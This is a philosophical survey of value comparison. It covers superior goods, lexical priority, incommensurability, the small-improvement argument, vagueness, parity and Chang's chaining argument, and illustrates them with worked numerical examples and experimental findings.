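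Griffin's version is coherent if a life's value is a pair of numbers, one for important goods and one for trivial goods. We can then rank lives in a lexical ordering, much as a dictionary orders words. The life with more of the important goods is better, and the trivial goods count only when there is a tie. Each year as an oyster adds the same amount to the second number and nothing to the first, so the oyster's life never becomes as good as Haydn's, even if its total pleasure has no upper limit. However, this ordering makes the important goods strongly superior, which is more than Griffin wanted.

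Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen that if any good is weakly superior to pleasure, and a single scale of real numbers can represent the whole ranking, then the numbers for ever larger amounts of pleasure must have an upper limit. Someone who defends choosing Haydn's life and wants to keep a single scale therefore has to accept this limit.

### A chain from the highest good to the lowest

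Haydn's life and the oyster's are different in kind, which is partly why it seems natural to think that no amount of the oyster's life could match Haydn's. But we can connect the two by small steps. We start with a year of Haydn's life, then take a year with slightly less musical insight, and continue until only mild pleasure is left. Each item in the chain is only a little worse than the one before. Jesper Ryberg argued in 2002 that if the first item is superior to the last, then some item in the chain must be superior to its immediate neighbour. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could matter so much, so Ryberg concluded that there are no superior goods.

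Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that Ryberg is wrong about strong superiority and right about weak superiority. They assume that the ranking is complete and transitive and that more of any good in the chain is better than less.

*The first good in a chain can be strongly superior to the last without any good in the chain being strongly superior to the next.* In an example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, one unit of the first good is worth 5, one unit of the second 3, and one unit of the third 2. Each further unit of a good adds half as much as the unit before. No amount of the third good reaches 4, so one unit of the first is better than any amount of the third. But three units of the second are worth 5.25, more than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit of the second.

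This possibility disappears if the ranking satisfies a condition called Independence. Under Independence, one thing is at least as good as another exactly when replacing the second with the first in any larger whole gives a whole that is at least as good. Strong superiority between the ends of the sequence then requires strong superiority between some pair of neighbours. Weak superiority also implies strong superiority, because if *k* oyster years are at least as good as one of Haydn's years, Independence makes 2*k* at least as good as two of them, 3*k* at least as good as three, and so on for his whole life. Anyone who thinks that some number of oyster years can match a single year of Haydn's life, but that no number can match the whole of it, must give up Independence or completeness.

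*Weak superiority between the two ends always requires weak superiority between some pair of neighbours.* The proof doesn't use Independence. Suppose a hundred units of the first good are better than any amount of the last. If they are also better than any amount of the second good, the first good is weakly superior to its neighbour. Otherwise, some amount of the second good is at least as good as the hundred units, and is therefore better than any amount of the last good. We can then repeat the reasoning from the second good onwards, and we must find such a pair by the end of the chain. In the example with 5, 3 and 2, two units of the first good are worth 7.5, while no amount of the second reaches 6.

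So anyone who defends even weak superiority and accepts a complete and transitive ranking has to accept that, somewhere in the chain, enough of one good is better than any amount of the next, even though the two goods differ only slightly in value. When they wrote *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree whether to give up superiority or to stop thinking of weak superiority as a drastic difference in value.

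A numerical example makes the second option look better. Suppose the values of two neighbouring goods have ceilings of 10 and 9.99. Enough of the first is then better than any amount of the second, but when there is plenty of both, the first is better by only about 0.01. Nebel, however, objects to the ceilings themselves. In their later chapter, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz add that the plausibility of a break depends on the goods. It is hard to believe that enough pleasure of one intensity is better than any amount of very slightly less intense pleasure, but a break is easier to accept in a chain that also involves goods such as achievement and knowledge. If they are right, the case for Haydn is stronger on an objective list theory than on a hedonist one.

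### A one-in-a-million chance of something better

Strong superiority also has odd consequences when people are unsure of the outcomes of their choices. Suppose achievement is strongly superior to pleasure, and someone can have either forty pleasant years for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of a single minor achievement. If we rank the options lexically by the expected amount of each good, the gamble is better because only the gamble has any expected achievement. This would still be true if the chance were one in a billion. Nearly everything people do slightly affects their chances of achieving something, so pleasure would hardly ever affect what they should choose.

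Michael Huemer, whose objection Nebel discusses, considers two ways to avoid this. One is to give the higher good priority only when it is certain, but it never is, so the priority would make no difference in practice. The other is to set a minimum probability. Huemer's example involves donations to charities, but the difficulty also arises within one life. Suppose the minimum is 10 per cent, and a person could take up either or both of two projects, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of a real achievement. Considered separately, neither project is worth giving up a large amount of pleasure for, so she shouldn't start the first or the second. But together they offer about an 11.6 per cent chance of at least one achievement, so she should start both, however much pleasure she has to give up.

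These problems do not affect every view on which an oyster's life, however long, is worth less than Haydn's. If Haydn's life is worth 15 and the value of the oyster's life follows the formula with a ceiling of 10, a one-in-a-million chance of being Haydn is worth 0.000015, about as much as seven and a half minutes as an oyster.

### Weaker kinds of priority

Nebel wants to keep the full value of every year of pleasure and still avoid the extremes of the lexical ordering. His solution, the lexical-threshold view, has two thresholds. The first, Δ, is the lead in important goods beyond which no amount of trivial goods can make up the difference. The second, δ, is the largest loss of trivial goods that a lead of exactly Δ outweighs. Life X is at least as good as life Y in any of these cases:

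- X is ahead in important goods by more than Δ.
- X has at least as much of both kinds of good.
- X is ahead in important goods and behind in trivial ones, and its lead divided by its shortfall is greater than Δ/δ.

Suppose Δ is 10 and δ is 40. A life that leads by 11 in important goods is better whatever pleasures it lacks. A lead of 2 makes up for losing fewer than 8 units of pleasure. If the loss is larger, the two lives are incommensurable. A life with fewer important goods can never be the better one, however much pleasure it contains, but if the gap is small, enough pleasure can make the two lives incommensurable.

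Nebel illustrates this with a friend who will die within days unless someone connects her to a machine that would give her mild pleasure for some number of years. He thinks connecting her would be permissible if the pleasure lasted long enough, though never obligatory. If she could otherwise have several more decades of good life in the real world, connecting her would be wrong however long the pleasure lasted.

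The view also weakens the objection from risk. A one-in-a-million chance of a minor achievement adds almost nothing to the expected amount of important goods, so the gamble is no longer better than forty pleasant years. But it is not worse either, so it is still permissible to give up the forty years for it. Nebel admits that this seems too permissive and replies that tiny probabilities cause trouble for theories of expected value generally. A more serious difficulty is that his view depends on there being incommensurable options, and he says in a footnote that he has come to seriously doubt whether there are any.

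Derek Parfit's reply to the chain argument, which Fanciullo sets out in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, also relies on gaps in the ranking. Parfit held that things of very different quality can often be compared only imprecisely. A writer's career may be no better than an investment banker's, and the banker's no better than a slightly more successful writer's, although the more successful writer's career is better than the other writer's. So "not better than" can hold at every step of a chain but fail between its ends. The first good can be lexically better than the last without being lexically better than the next one in the chain.

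Parfit applied this to populations. Fanciullo objects that it doesn't help when the lives in a chain differ only in length. Enough people living a single minute of ecstasy each would then be better than many people with long and excellent lives. This objection has less force within one life, where a great many ecstatic minutes add up to a long and ecstatic life.

A different problem does carry over, because Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a version of their result that doesn't assume a complete ranking. If no amount of the last good in the chain is better than some particular amount of the first, then the chain includes an amount of one good that no amount of the next, slightly worse good is better than. Nebel accepts this and compares it with the puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Some lives must be excellent and others not, though nobody can find the exact point where excellence ends.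 The comparison explains why the break is hard to locate, but not why so much should depend on it. Nebel does point out that people already give great weight to other vague distinctions, such as whether a person's consent was free and informed.

Dorsey (2011), in *First steps in an axiology of goals*, suggests why some goods might deserve special weight. He distinguishes "global projects", such as being a philosopher or climbing K2, from "satisfactions", such as a lollipop or a drink of water. A global project unifies what a person does and decides over a substantial part of their life. Dorsey imagines Jane, who could become a successful writer or pursue a series of unconnected cheap thrills. He thinks no amount of cheap thrills would compensate her for failing to become a writer. A project gives the events in it a shared meaning that a series of thrills lacks, however long the series is.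 Years of rejection, for example, can become steps towards a first novel.

This is a better explanation than intensity, because it identifies something that more of the lesser good could never supply. But it does not justify strict priority. If trading an improvement in a project for satisfactions never made anyone better off, Jane would have to give up every pleasant evening of her life for a slightly better book. Dorsey defended nearly this claim in earlier work, but says in a footnote that he now finds it "far too strong".

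### Moreno's impossibility result

It would be useful to know whether any rule for comparing lives can avoid all these difficulties. Moreno (2025), in *The (im)possibility of prudence*, argues that none can, if we accept six conditions that seem reasonable. She treats a life as a series of equally long periods, each with its own level of well-being, and adapts a theorem that Arrhenius proved about populations by putting periods in the place of people. The conditions, stated informally, are these:

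1. The ranking of lives is transitive.
2. Of two equally long lives, each at a constant level, the one at the higher level is better.
3. Raising the level of every period in a life and adding more periods at a positive level does not make the life worse.
4. If one period drops by one unit, raising enough of the lower periods to its new level makes up for the loss.
5. If one period drops by one unit, raising enough other periods from barely good to extremely good makes up for the loss.
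6. Adding enough periods that are barely worth living will not always make a life with terrible suffering better than an excellent life.

The conflict arises from repeating small steps. Take a life with some periods at level 100 and a huge number at level 1. By the fourth condition, we can lower the periods at 100 to 99 if we raise enough of the others from 1 to 99. We can then lower all of these to 98 in exchange for raising still more, and continue until every period is at a low level. Repeating the fifth condition lets us lower individual periods to agony. The first condition links these steps, and with the second and third we reach a life of agony and faint pleasure that is better than an excellent one, which the sixth condition rules out.

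Moreno examines five responses. The first is to drop the third condition by setting a critical level that a period must exceed to make a life better. With a critical level of 20, four periods at level 10 total −40, and a single period at −10 totals −30. A short life of pure suffering therefore counts as better than a longer life that is pleasant throughout. Moreno rejects this, and it is hard to accept as a view about what is good for the person living the life.

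Someone who simply adds up well-being drops the sixth condition instead. The usual defence is that later pleasure compensates the person who suffered, whereas pleasure that goes to someone else does not. Moreno suspects that this seems plausible partly because people value a long life in itself. To remove that influence, she makes each period a million years long. One life has three million years of the best things there are. The other has three million years of torture, followed by any number of million-year periods that are barely worth living. She finds it extremely repugnant to call the second life better, though she grants that intuitions about such long spans may be unreliable.

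A third way out is to limit which gains can count against which losses, but this means denying that "better than" is transitive. The fourth is to adopt Nebel's lexical-threshold view and drop the fourth condition. This leaves gaps in the ranking. It can also imply that a short, extremely happy life is better than a decently happy life that goes on for ever, which is harder to accept than preferring Haydn to an oyster.

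The last option is Moreno's own proposal, the Negative Lexicality View, which drops the fifth condition. It has a threshold only for unbearable suffering and adds up everything else in the ordinary way. No amount of mild pleasure can make up for enough unbearable suffering. Moreno doesn't choose between the last four options, but she thinks this one best balances the value of a long, rather dull life against the thought that some torment can't be compensated for. The view has a serious drawback for anyone who started from Crisp's case, because if Haydn's life has no more unbearable suffering than the oyster's, everything else is simply added up and a long enough oyster life is better.

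The theorem also depends on dividing a life into periods, each with its own level. If Dorsey is right that a project gives meaning to the years it unites, a list of these levels may leave out much of what makes Haydn's life good. Moreno herself allows that we may be able to assess well-being only for a life as a whole.

### Money to leave a spouse

People sometimes refuse a trade as if one good had strict priority over the other. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagines someone offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would be indignant at the offer, and so they seem to rank their spouse's company above any amount of money.

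Raz denies this. The same people might take a job for the salary even though it keeps them away from home for a month. If companionship were more valuable than money, anyone who gave up companionship for money would be acting against reason, which Raz doesn't believe. He thinks that the two are incommensurable, and that regarding them this way is part of being a spouse or a friend. Someone willing to put a price on a friend's company is, on his view, not fully capable of friendship. This is known as constitutive incommensurability, because the belief that friendship and money can't be ranked partly constitutes the friendship. It explains why the job is acceptable and the offer is not, since separation is only a side effect of the job but is the very thing the offer pays for.

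Ruth Chang objected in "Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends" (2001). If a spouse's company is not better than the money, then someone who takes the money has not chosen anything worse, and it is hard to see why the offer should make anyone indignant. Chang thinks it more plausible that friends regard friendship as emphatically better than money. This explains the refusal more simply, but it doesn't by itself explain why people accept a job that also pays them to spend the month apart. Perhaps people refuse because of what accepting such a payment would mean, whatever they think the month is worth. The woman with the posting abroad could then be insulted by a cheque for dropping her friends and still accept a salary for work that means she will rarely see them. Her refusing the cheque would not be evidence that friendship is strongly superior to anything the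 posting offers.

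## Lawyer or clarinettist: options that cannot be ranked

Joseph Raz's best-known example of two options that cannot be ranked is a choice between careers. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and is equally suited to both. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, the slightest improvement to one should make it the better career, yet few people torn between law and music would find that an extra ten dollars of salary settled the matter.

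### Why the careers can't be equally good

Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with slightly higher pay is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with slightly higher pay is not better than the musical career.

The conclusion is that the original careers are not equally good either, so none of the three familiar relations holds between them.

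The argument assumes that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. The better-paid legal career is better than the original one. If the original legal career and the musical career were equally good, the better-paid legal career would therefore also be better than the musical career, which the third premise denies. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, give a second derivation that puts one career in the other's place. It relies on the same assumption, though it seems to avoid it, because the swap is legitimate only if equally good things are better and worse than all the same things. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, derive the conclusion from two principles that few people dispute: "at least as good as" is transitive, and one thing is better than another exactly when it is at least as good as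 the other but the other is not at least as good as it.

Someone who accepts all three premises can still hold that "better than" is transitive. "Neither better nor worse than" is not transitive, because it holds between each legal career and the musical one but not between the two legal careers.

The argument began as a point about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa used it in 1974 against expected utility theory's assumption that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Dorr and colleagues credit de Sousa with the first version, but Luce's came earlier. In the 1980s Raz, Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to value. This made the conclusion much stronger,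 because a gap in someone's preferences may only mean that they haven't made up their mind, while a gap in the ranking of careers means that there is no fact about which is better for them to discover.

The example of the woman with the posting abroad shows how all three premises could be true together. On a weighted sum, with achievement and pleasure each given a weight of 1, the posting scores higher than the job near home if the weight of friendship is below 1.25. With an extra tenth of a unit of achievement, the posting scores higher if that weight is below 1.275. Suppose that every weight for friendship from 1 to 1.5 is admissible, and that one option is better than another only if it scores higher at every admissible weight. Then neither option is better than the other. The improved posting is better than the original posting, but it still isn't better than the job near home. The posting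 scores higher than the job at every admissible weight only when its achievement score rises above 10.

However, the range from 1 to 1.5 could mean that one weight in it is correct and she doesn't know which, or that the word "better" is too vague to single one out. Neither would show that the options can't be placed in a single ranking.

### Raz's conclusion

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable. In his view, it is false that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one, worse than it or equally good.

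This does not follow from the premises, which show at most that the careers are incommensurable. Incommensurable careers are incomparable only if better, worse and equally good are the only ways they can compare. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that people who explain hard comparisons by incomparability, ignorance or vagueness all assume this. She proposes a fourth relation, parity.

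Raz also needs to explain where incomparability begins. Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that even if two values are incomparable, an outstanding example of one is usually comparable with a very poor example of the other. A distinguished legal career is surely better than the career of a clarinettist who can't keep a job. So two careers are not incomparable just because one is in law and the other is in music. If we compare careers using a range of weights, incomparability ends where all the weights produce the same ranking, but then we need to know why only those weights are admissible.

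If the two careers can't be ranked, comparing them also can't give anyone a reason to choose one. Chang notes that on a common view of rational choice, a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative. If that view is correct and incomparability is widespread, many of the most important choices in a life can't be rationally justified.

### Ignorance

Neither career *seems* better to a person torn between law and music. The first premise is that neither *is* better, but one could be better without seeming so. Donald Regan defended complete comparability, at least for the sense of "good" that G. E. Moore used. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, defends the related view that hard choices are hard because we don't know, and cannot find out, how the options compare. Schulz says that philosophers often mention this view but rarely defend it.

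If ignorance is the explanation, the better-paid legal career has a definite place in the ranking, but nobody can see it. Suppose the correct weight of friendship is 1.3. The job near home is then better than the posting by 0.2, and adding a tenth of a unit of achievement to the posting reduces the gap to 0.1. If the correct weight is 1.26, the same improvement makes the posting better. Either way, the woman would be foolish to base her choice on the improvement, because it is tiny compared with her uncertainty about the weight. The ignorance view therefore explains well why small improvements leave people torn. It rejects the first or the third premise, depending on the facts, and its defenders don't have to say which.

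The hidden fact is harder to believe in. Someone who can't tell which of two trees is taller knows what would settle the question. The woman seems unlikely to learn from further experience of achievement and friendship that the weight is 1.26 and not 1.3, and it is unclear what would make either figure correct. Dorr and colleagues find similar doubts in Parfit, Amartya Sen, John Maynard Keynes and Hans Kamp, though about different subjects. Sen's example is inequality, which has several aspects, so one distribution can be more unequal than another in some aspects and less unequal in others. If nothing favours one way of weighing these aspects, it seems arbitrary to insist that one distribution must be more unequal than the other, or that the two must be equally unequal.

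### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

Vagueness in the word "better" would explain why no weight stands out, without requiring a hidden fact. Some men are clearly bald, others clearly aren't, and for some in between, counting hairs would not help. "Better" may have borderline cases too. On this reading, our concept of a good life allows any weight from 1 to 1.5, so it is indeterminate whether the posting is better than the job near home. Slightly improving the posting leaves this indeterminate. But each weight still ranks the two options. On the usual treatment of vagueness, a statement is definitely true if it is true however its vague words are made precise. So it is definitely true that one option is better or that they are equally good, even though there is no answer as to which.

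Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that we cannot use the argument to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. That seems right. The person choosing between law and music can justifiably say that neither career is definitely better and that the pay rise doesn't make the legal one definitely better. But it doesn't follow that the careers are not equally good, let alone that no comparative relation holds between them.

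John Broome went further and argued in 1997 that vagueness rules incommensurability out. His argument compares a fixed musical career with a line of legal careers running from dreadful to superb. Those at the bottom are clearly worse than the musical career, and those at the top are clearly better. He supposes that the middle contains a zone of legal careers that are neither better nor worse than the musical one, nor equally good. Since "better" is vague, we would expect the top of this zone to be blurred, so that it is indeterminate whether some legal careers are better than the musical one.

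Broome's collapsing principle excludes such careers. In the wording that Dorr and colleagues use, if *y* is not better than *x*, and it is not definitely false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Take a legal career in the blurred region:

1. The musical career isn't better than this legal career, because it isn't better even than the poorer ones in the zone below.
2. It isn't definitely false that this legal career is better than the musical one.
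3. By the collapsing principle, this legal career is better than the musical one.

But we assumed that it was indeterminate whether the legal career is better. So the zone cannot have a blurred edge, and if it exists, a difference of one dollar must be enough to move a legal career out of it. Broome could not believe that the edge was so sharp, and concluded that throughout the zone it is indeterminate which career is better.

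He defended the principle by arguing that the slightest asymmetry is enough to make one thing better than another, just as the slightest tilt of a pair of scales shows that one object is heavier. If one career has some claim to be better and the other has none, the first has the advantage.

Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome about incommensurability but think the principle is false. In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. Suppose the old bronze weighs 100 kilograms and the crown 5. The old bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the old bronze, so the principle implies that the statue weighs more than 100 kilograms. By the same reasoning, it weighs less than 105. But the statue must weigh either 100 or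 105, since nobody thinks that only part of the crown belongs to it.

A defender could reply that the vagueness here lies in what counts as the statue, whereas Broome needs the principle only for vagueness in the comparison itself. But the principle has problems in such cases too. Imagine two careers that are exactly alike except that one brings fame after death, and suppose it is vague whether posthumous fame makes a career any better for the person who has it. The career without fame isn't better, and it isn't definitely false that the other one is, so the principle implies that the career with fame is better. But it could be better only if posthumous fame counted, which we assumed was vague. The encyclopedia lists several attempts to defend the principle or revised versions of it, but the principle is too controversial to settle the question alone.

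Chang makes a separate objection to the line of careers in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*. A small change to a career may introduce a consideration that did not matter before, or make the career worse by upsetting the balance among its other features. We therefore can't assume that every career belongs to a smooth series of better and better ones. This weakens Broome's argument as a general proof, though adding a few dollars of salary at a time looks as if it could produce such a series.

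The vagueness reading can be defended without the collapsing principle, as long as it is the better explanation of the hard cases. It is attractive because almost everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains these cases, we do not need to posit a further kind of gap.

Chang thinks that vagueness does not explain hard cases. If it is indeterminate whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he counts as bald, and no question remains. But if we stipulate that banking is a better career than interior design, the question of how the two careers really compare is still open. Chang calls the question that remains in hard cases "resolutional remainder".

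The contrast is real, but it may arise because nobody's life depends on where we draw the line for baldness. Suppose it is vague whether a certain career is good at all, without comparing it to any other. Stipulating that it counts as good would leave the person who has to live it just as unsure. So the remainder may come from how much the answer matters to us, in which case vagueness would also leave a remainder when the answer matters.

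### What "better" allows

Dorr and colleagues instead defend comparability by arguing from how comparative words work. They claim that if we can assess each of two things for some quality, then one of them has at least as much of it as the other. They apply this to "funnier" and "healthier" as well as "better".

Part of their evidence is that everyone infers from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Most relations do not allow inferences like this one. For example, if my carburettor isn't part of your computer, it doesn't follow that your computer is part of my carburettor. An opponent could suggest that we use comparative words only when we assume that the things are comparable. But then it should sound presumptuous to say, of two papers with very different merits, that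 even if Taylor's is as good as Kyle's she won't get an A, and in fact this sounds perfectly normal.

Their second argument starts from the claim that a good career is better than one that isn't good. If the pay of a good legal career falls ten dollars at a time until the career is no longer good, there must be two legal careers, ten dollars apart, of which only the better-paid one is good. If the small-improvement argument works elsewhere, it should work here too, so some musical career should be incommensurable with both. But that musical career is either good, and so better than the worse-paid legal career, or not good, and so worse than the better-paid one. An opponent must therefore say that incommensurability disappears exactly where careers stop being good, or deny that good careers are always better than careers that aren't good. The same problem arises for "very good" and "extremely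 good", so anyone who gives the first answer must accept a series of these unexplained breaks.

Dorr and colleagues think the premises of the small-improvement argument seem true mostly because of vagueness. When people say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, they mean only that he isn't definitely one or the other. Similarly, "Neither career is better" may mean only that neither is definitely better. Dorr and colleagues note that defenders of incommensurability tend to hedge here, writing that we "might claim" that neither option is better or that we may not be able to decide. They also suspect that the argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee calls two CVs equally good, it would be silly to object that one more term of teaching would not have made one candidate's CV the better of the two. "Equally good" is often a rough description,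 and people making the argument may switch from a rough standard to a precise one without noticing.

Dorr and colleagues hold that the better-paid legal career is definitely either better than the musical one, worse, or equally good, although it may be vague which. The three premises can't all be true, even if none of them is definitely false. One drawback of this view is that, at some point, a single extra cent turns a worse career into a better one. They find this no stranger than a single cent turning a career that isn't good into one that is. In a companion paper, they draw controversial conclusions from comparability about preference, confidence and choice, and admit that some readers will see these as further reasons to reject it.

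Opponents can dispute parts of the linguistic evidence. The inference about the two papers is less compelling when the negation is spelled out: "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better." Dorr and colleagues concede this but reply that a valid inference need not look obvious in every wording.

The argument about good careers also has less force against someone who explains gaps by a range of weights. Suppose a career is good only if it reaches a certain standard on every admissible weight, and not good only if it falls short on every one. Any good career is then better than any career that is not good. Other careers reach the standard on some weights but not on others, and as the pay falls, a legal career passes through this group before it becomes not good. Careers in this group are neither good nor not good, so anyone who holds this view must reject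 the law of excluded middle (the principle that every statement is either true or has a true negation), which Dorr and colleagues take for granted.

The reply that seems to me hardest to answer starts by accepting everything they claim about the word "better". They don't deny that some relations, such as "better on every admissible weight", leave some options unranked, and they could accept that this one leaves the posting and the job near home unranked. Someone deciding how to live may care more about that relation than about "better", because which option is better would depend on a choice of weights that nothing supports. Accepting their claims means giving up Raz's conclusion as he stated it, but most of what made his example troubling remains.

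### Asking people who have no theory

The premises rest on what seems true of particular cases, and philosophers' impressions may not be typical. Messerli and Reuter put such cases to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In their first study, some participants made a comparison meant to be hard, between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist. Others made one meant to be easy, between successful careers at two New York law firms. Each participant could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then answered again with two extra days of holiday added to one legal career, and finally compared that career with and without the extra days. The table shows the participants whose answers continued to fit the small-improvement argument.

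| | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 99 | 97 |
| Called the original options neither better nor worse | 42 | 92 |
| Of these, gave the same answer after the extra holidays | 33 | 9 |
| Of these, said the holidays made the same career better | 20 | 1 |

The difference in the third row is large. Two days of holiday nearly always decided the choice for people who saw no difference between two law firms, but usually didn't for people who saw no difference between law and art. The second study found a similar but weaker pattern. Among people neutral between a weekly evening with friends and weekly sport, 60 per cent were still neutral when the evening came with a dollar. Among those neutral between two fitness clubs, 77 per cent chose the club that came with the dollar.

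Fewer people accepted the whole argument than the paper's summary suggests. Messerli and Reuter report that a substantial majority "violate transitivity" in hard cases, by which they mean accepting all three premises, but they count only people who had already accepted the first and third. In the first study, 99 people compared law with art, and more than half ranked one career above the other at the start. Only 33 accepted the first and third premises, and 20 of those accepted all three, a share that the study's test did not distinguish from chance. In the second study, 71 per cent of those who had stayed neutral accepted all three, or about 17 of 105 people. Moreover, these people had not made the mistake that "violate transitivity" suggests, since "better than" can remain transitive when all three premises hold.

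In a later paper, *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli found that most people showed the pattern only when a hard choice was important. That fits poorly with the earlier result, in which the pattern was somewhat more common for friends and sport than for a choice of career, even though less was at stake.

Messerli and Reuter also tested whether people regard such options as strictly incomparable. Of 155 people, 71 said a career in law was neither better nor worse than one in architecture. They then said how many extra days of holiday would make them favour one of the careers, and how important holidays were to them. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, only the appeal of the holidays could sway people, so those who cared more about holidays should need fewer extra days. People wanted about nine days on average, and the number they wanted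 had almost no correlation with how much they cared about holidays (*r* = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter took this as evidence that people can compare the careers, if only roughly.

The inference is weak. If the careers are roughly comparable, people who value holidays more should also need fewer of them, because each day is a bigger improvement. The missing correlation is puzzling on either view, and with 71 people a modest correlation would have been easy to miss. Participants could only answer from 0 to 21 days, so they couldn't say that no number would be enough. Raz can also accept that a big enough improvement would make one career better.

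The studies do show that people other than philosophers share the reaction behind the argument. Many people who can't choose between two very different options are unmoved by a small bonus to one of them, but they respond differently when the options are similar. Anyone who thinks hard cases are ordinary ties has to explain that difference.

But the answers don't show whether the cause is incomparability, ignorance or vagueness. "Neither better nor worse" was the only choice for people who thought the careers equally good, for those who couldn't tell, and for those who thought there was no answer. Messerli and Reuter believe that their results refute Regan, because people unsure of their own preferences would hardly remain unsure once a bonus was added. But people would remain unsure if their uncertainty was larger than the bonus, as it surely is when the bonus is two days of holiday and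 the choice is between whole careers. A questionnaire with a separate answer for each of these attitudes would show which of them people have. It still would not show whether they were right, because the choice would feel much the same whether there was no fact about which career was better or a fact that nobody could discover.

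## Accountant or skydiver: rough equality and parity

Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but not Raz's conclusion that the careers it applies to are incomparable. In one of her examples, the careers are accounting and skydiving. She thinks that the two can be compared, but that neither is better and they are not equally good.

### Two poets and a novelist

Derek Parfit's idea that very different things can be compared only imprecisely goes back to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The first poet and the novelist are of broadly similar merit, and neither is the worse candidate. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but it doesn't follow that the second poet is better than the novelist, because we can compare poets with one another more finely than we can compare a poet with a novelist. Parfit still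 thought a poet and a novelist could be compared, since many poets would be worse candidates than this novelist.

Parfit called the relation rough comparability, and later imprecise equality. James Griffin called it "rough equality" and argued for it in much the same way. Griffin's label can mislead, because in everyday speech two things are roughly equal when they are close in value, even if one is slightly better. Parfit's poet and novelist are not close in that sense, since neither is better by any amount.

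As Chang reads him, Parfit kept the three familiar relations and allowed each a precise and a rough version. She proposes a separate fourth relation, parity, which she says has nothing to do with roughness. Even if the accountant and the skydiver knew everything about both careers and compared them as carefully as anyone can, the careers would still be on a par.

### A line of ever worse sculptors

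Chang's main argument that such options are comparable is the chaining argument. Her original version asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. It goes as follows:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, is comparable with Mozart, because he is clearly less creative.
3. A line of possible sculptors connects Talentlessi with Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in only one respect.
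4. Between two very different things, a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

If the first and last statements are both true, some relation other than the familiar three must hold between Mozart and Michelangelo.

We can apply the Talentlessi argument to the two careers by starting with a bad skydiving career. A skydiver who gets two bookings a month, is always in debt and can't stand the people she jumps with clearly has a worse career than a decent accountant. We can then improve her career slightly, one respect at a time, with a little more money, a slightly better plane or a more agreeable colleague, until it becomes the original skydiving career. If no single step can make it incomparable with the accounting career, the two original careers are comparable.

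The argument assumes that a suitable line exists, but it does not need the controversial assumption that comparability is transitive. Chang admits that small changes sometimes add up to a new kind of value. If we keep raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000, the lawyer eventually joins the very rich, which may matter to the comparison in a way that a few more dollars did not. Chang suggests giving the earlier careers in the line a small amount of the new value, or working from both ends by improving one career and making the other worse. To show merely that parity is possible, she also needs a suitable line for only one pair of options.

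### Can a small difference end comparability?

Most of the dispute is about the fourth statement. Chang finds it hard to believe that a tiny change could take two careers from having some evaluative difference to having none, "not even a zero difference".

Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we could not compare one person's well-being with another's, and ranked a situation higher only if someone was better off in it and nobody was worse off. A situation in which you have 10 and I have 9 would then be incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. Raising your 9 to 10 would make the second situation better. She therefore restricts the principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another.

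The same thing could happen within one life. For the woman choosing between a posting abroad and a job near home, the job near home scores 4 for achievement, 7 for friendship and 5 for pleasure. A dismal posting that scores 1, 3 and 5 is clearly worse, since it is behind on two goods and ahead on none. If its achievement score rises gradually, the posting moves ahead on achievement once that score passes 4. Someone who thinks that achievement and friendship can't be balanced at all will say that the two jobs stop being comparable at that point. Chang would reply that people do balance them, and that a posting somewhat ahead on achievement may still be clearly worse. That is plausible for a score of 4.1, but it leaves open whether balancing still gives an answer at 9.

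In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the principle may seem true only because "comparable" is vague. He compares the chaining argument with a sorites, an argument that exploits a vague word by repeating a small step. For example, someone with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so someone with a million pounds isn't rich.

Chang had anticipated the charge. She replied that comparability doesn't come in degrees, as wealth does, though she did not claim that this settled the matter. Her main reply was that an arbitrary decision can settle a borderline case but could not settle whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, so theirs is not a borderline case. She added that if two things definitely stand in none of the three familiar relations, there must be a fourth relation for it to be indeterminate whether they are comparable.

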